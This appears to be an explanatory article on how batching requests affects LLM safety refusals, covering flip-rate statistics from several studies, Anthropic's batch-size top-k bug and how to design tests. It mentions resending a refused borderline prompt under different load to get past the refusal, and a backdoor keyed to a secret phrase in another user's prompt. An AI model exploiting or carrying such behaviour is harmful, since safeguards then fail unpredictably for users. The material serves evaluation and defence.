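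Study C in Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) tested each model on 468 safety prompts, both alone and in batches of eight. The other seven requests in a batch were all harmless, all jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or all prompts that normally lead to refusals. The largest difference between a model's refusal rate alone and its rate in any of these batch types was 1.06 percentage points. The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 points.

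This null result is weaker than the 4.7 points suggest, because timing data confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 2,466 of 11,151 cases (22.1%). If the requests in the other cases did not share a batch, they could not have affected each other, and a change of 4.7 points overall would require a change of about 21 points among the confirmed cases. Some unconfirmed requests probably did share a batch, so the real sensitivity is somewhere between 4.7 and 21 points.

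The few flips in Study C mostly made answers less safe. Kadadekar pools three of the four kinds of batch and finds that 28 of the 31 flips were unsafe, with a 95% interval from 75% to 97%. But all three comparisons use the same prompts and the same results from running each prompt alone. If a prompt's answer changes whenever it runs in a batch of eight, the pooled count can include it three times, so the interval is too narrow. Given this and Study B's opposite result, there is little basis for saying that batching generally makes models less safe.

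In Study D, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 cases from Study A in which the scoring program had recorded a flip. Each case ran on an H100, alone and in a batch. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with the batch-invariant kernels. These kernels removed the differences in the texts themselves, so a quirk of the scoring program cannot explain the result.

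According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026), only 4 of the 22 flips on the H100 concerned jailbreak prompts, and the other 18 concerned bias or truthfulness. Another 33 cases that had flipped in Study A, which ran on a laptop GPU, did not flip again on the H100, and only 15 of the 22 that did flip went in the original direction. Which prompts flip, and which way, therefore seems to depend on the hardware, as expected from rounding. A list of fragile prompts from one GPU may be of little use on another.

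The paper appeared at an ICML workshop in 2026 and has one author. Most of the models were small, with one to three billion weights in Studies A, C and D. Answers in Studies A and D were limited to 256 tokens, so these studies did not test models that reason for thousands of tokens before deciding whether to refuse. Kadadekar acknowledges most of these limits and does not claim that batching is unsafe in general, but recommends testing each model under its actual serving conditions.

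### Where the 0.16% comes from

Kadadekar estimates that 0.16% of safety answers really changed in Study A. It would be natural to assume that this is 17 flips out of 31,410 answers, but that would be 0.05%. The appendices show that it comes from multiplying two rates:

0.6% × 17/63 ≈ 0.16%

The scoring program originally reported a 0.6% flip rate for safety prompts, and 17 of the 63 reviewed cases were real. The total of 31,410 is the wrong denominator because it includes capability questions, answers from prompts run alone, and a separate experiment on quantisation.

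The published counts of 468 safety prompts, three models and five batch sizes above one give 7,020 comparisons. The program first recorded 41 flips, or 0.58%. Five were errors caused by curly apostrophes, which left 36, or 0.51%. Multiplying this corrected rate by the reviewer's 17/63 would give 0.14%, about the same as the capability rate, so the apparent excess of safety flips in Study A disappears after review.

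Banterhearts Research Lab gives a range of 0.10% to 0.24% for the estimate. The range covers only the statistical uncertainty in the fraction 17/63, not possible errors by the reviewer or the uncertainty in the 0.6%. The reports also do not explain why the reviewer had 63 cases when they list only 49 changed safety labels before the correction and 44 after it. The estimate is best read as "one or two in a thousand" for these models and prompts.

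### How many prompts a test needs

If the flip rate is p, a test of n independent prompts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one flip. For a 95% chance, a test needs about 3,000 prompts at a flip rate of 0.10%, 1,870 at 0.16% and 1,250 at 0.24%. At the 0.16% rate, running 468 prompts on one model at one batch size would find no flips 47% of the time.

Running the same prompts at more batch sizes helps less than adding new prompts, because a prompt near a tie may flip at several sizes. The five scoring errors that *Technical Report 138 v2* removed all came from one prompt. Study A's 7,020 comparisons therefore contain less information than 7,020 different prompts would.

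A test that finds no flips still leaves room for a substantial flip rate. The highest rate consistent with zero flips, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 55 cases in Study D, this is 5.3%, so going by the count alone, the batch-invariant kernels could still leave one flip in about every 19 such cases. There are better reasons to expect no flips. All 55 texts were identical, as they should be when kernels add numbers in a fixed order. All three models are also on vLLM's list of models on which its developers have tested the mode.

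These tests need far fewer prompts because they compare each prompt with itself. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful prompts, and batching lowers this by 0.16 points. With different prompts in each condition, an evaluator would need nearly a million per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change, because chance differences between the prompts would hide it. Running the same prompts in both conditions removes those differences and shows which individual responses flip.

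Showing that flips favour one direction takes more data. If both directions are equally likely, five flips all go the same way 6.3% of the time, so a test needs at least six flips to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. At a flip rate of 0.16%, about 3,750 prompts would produce six flips on average, and all six would have to go the same way.

### Selected prompts and real traffic

The measured flip rate depends heavily on how the researchers chose the prompts. The table shows three safety results from Study A, its repeat and Study D, all for the same three models and before any manual review.

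| Prompts | Safety flip rate |
|---|---|
| All 468 safety prompts | 0.51% |
| 107 prompts chosen partly because their answers had been borderline | 1.68% |
| 44 safety cases chosen because they had already flipped | 50% |

The last row is the safety part of Study D, which retested 44 cases already known to flip. With standard kernels, 22 of them flipped again. This rate of one half applies only to known flips, not to all answers. Selecting known flips makes sense for testing whether a different kernel removes them, because a random sample would contain too few.

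To estimate a rate in traffic, an evaluator has to weight each kind of prompt by how common it is. Suppose that 1% of requests are borderline and flip 20% of the time, while the other 99% flip 0.01% of the time. The overall rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.21%

Testing only the borderline requests would give a rate almost 100 times too high. Even the full set of 468 prompts is not a sample of user traffic, because it consists of safety tests and most users ask about other things.

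A low average can still matter to a large service. If users sent 100,000 prompts a day similar to Kadadekar's safety prompts, a rate of 0.16% would change about 160 answers compared with a test on single prompts. The risk is also uneven across prompts. Someone whose borderline request the model refuses can resend it under a different load, and their chance of success depends on that prompt's own flip rate, which could be far above 0.16%.

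### A fault at certain batch sizes

Rounding flips are rare, but they can appear at any batch size where the kernels add numbers in a different order. A programming fault can make answers badly wrong at some batch sizes and not affect others. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a fault in the software that served its Claude models on Google's TPU chips.

When Claude chooses a token, the server considers only the most likely candidates. It used an operation called approximate top-k to find them quickly. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter. But a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

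The bug had existed for some time without causing harm. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0, and added a workaround. The company later traced the disappearance to a mismatch in number formats. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to float32, so the token computed as most likely could differ between parts of the program.

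In late August 2025, Anthropic released new code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding the top-k bug, which then began to affect users. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It reversed the change for Haiku on September 4 and for Opus on September 12, then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one.

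This kind of error can occur without a near tie. If the operation drops the most likely token, the server has to choose another, even when the first had a large lead. The low flip rates that Kadadekar measured therefore can't be used to estimate how much damage such a fault can do.

Anthropic gives several reasons why it took weeks to find the cause:

- Its evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
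- The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too much.
- Two other bugs were active at the same time, with different symptoms on different platforms. One of these, and not the top-k bug, put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.
- The top-k bug came and went with unrelated changes, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

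The account does not give the affected batch sizes or the sizes used in the evaluations, so it is unclear whether Anthropic missed the bug because it tested in small batches. The case does show that a fault that depends on batch size can get past benchmarks, spot checks and a limited first release in a large commercial service.

Testing more prompts does not help find a fault if none of them run at an affected batch size. Suppose a fault occurs only in batches of exactly 24, which make up 2% of a server's decode steps. A test with batches of 1, 8 and 32 would never find it, but a 500-token answer from that server would include 10 affected steps on average. The batch size often stays the same for several steps, so some answers would have no affected steps and others many more than 10.

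Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and nothing in its account suggests it did so deliberately. But if batch size depends on load, a fault that occurs at certain batch sizes will still make quality vary with load. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which would cover the batch sizes used for real requests.

### Designing a test

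To learn how a model behaves in large batches, an evaluator should test the system that users will reach, matching the weights, hardware, software and settings that an operator would log for an audit. Matching the number format is especially important. In the repeat of Study A, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score on harmful prompts fell from 0.80 with 8-bit weights to 0.20 with weights of about 2 bits. This drop is far larger than any effect of batch size in these studies.

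The evaluator then runs each prompt alone and in batches, and compares its answers. The batch sizes should include odd and intermediate values as well as powers of two, up to the largest size the server allows. If the engine pads batches to standard sizes, the test should cover each of those sizes. Replaying recorded traffic also tests the changing mix of prefill and decode, which fixed batches leave out.

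Sending requests at the same time does not guarantee that they share a batch. In one part of Study A, the researchers sent 1, 4 or 8 requests at once to Ollama, a program for running models locally. The average safety score was identical at all three levels for every model and format. *Technical Report 138 v2* suggests that Ollama was probably processing the requests one after another, in which case the experiment did not test batching. A scheduler log of which requests ran together at each step would show whether they were batched, and would also have solved the main problem with Study C.

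The neighbouring requests should vary in length and content, because copies of the test prompt would hide the effect of a shared quantisation scale. The following comparisons help separate the possible causes of a difference.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same prompt alone, several times | Random timing in a kernel, or a change in the cache |
| The same complete batch, several times | The same causes |
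| The prompt alone and in batches of different sizes | Dependence on batch size, from rounding, functional dependence or a fault |
| Neighbours with different words but the same lengths | Functional dependence, or in a mixture-of-experts model possibly rounding |
| Alone and in a batch, both with batch-invariant kernels | A cause other than the order of additions |

Repeated runs are especially important when the evaluator does not control the service. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues note in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* that users of such services commonly get varying outputs under settings that should be deterministic. An outside evaluator can repeat prompts at different times of day, but needs the provider's help to learn or set the batch sizes.

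Capability controls show whether batching affects safety in particular or answers in general. Their answers should be about as long as those to the safety prompts. The answers to the multiple-choice questions in Study A probably were not. At least two reviewers should read every pair of answers whose label changed, without knowing which answer came from the batch. They should also read some pairs whose text changed but whose label did not, because a scoring program can miss real flips as well as report false ones.

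Counting changed texts is an easy first step because they are much more common than flips. In its appendices, *Conclusive Report 138-143* suggests extra monitoring for models where more than 15% of texts change between a batch of one and the production size. That threshold comes from 15 models, and nobody has validated it on others. It also depends on answer length, because long solutions could exceed it without many real flips, as in the GSM8K experiment by Xin and colleagues.

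Even a large test of this kind can't rule out functional dependence, because the effect may require a particular combination of batch size and neighbours. For example, a model with limited expert capacity can drop many tokens at some batch sizes and almost none at others. Someone who deliberately alters a model can make the effect depend on an even rarer condition, such as a secret phrase in another user's prompt or a chosen input on one type of GPU.

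The evaluator therefore also has to inspect the model and its serving code, mainly for limits on expert capacity, quantisation scales that cover several requests, batch normalisation in training mode, faulty masks, and any rule that changes a setting with the batch size. Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker can help with some models, but it relies on a correct compiler, so it could not have ruled out the top-k bug at Anthropic. To find a fault like that, the evaluator has to run the compiled system at the affected batch sizes.
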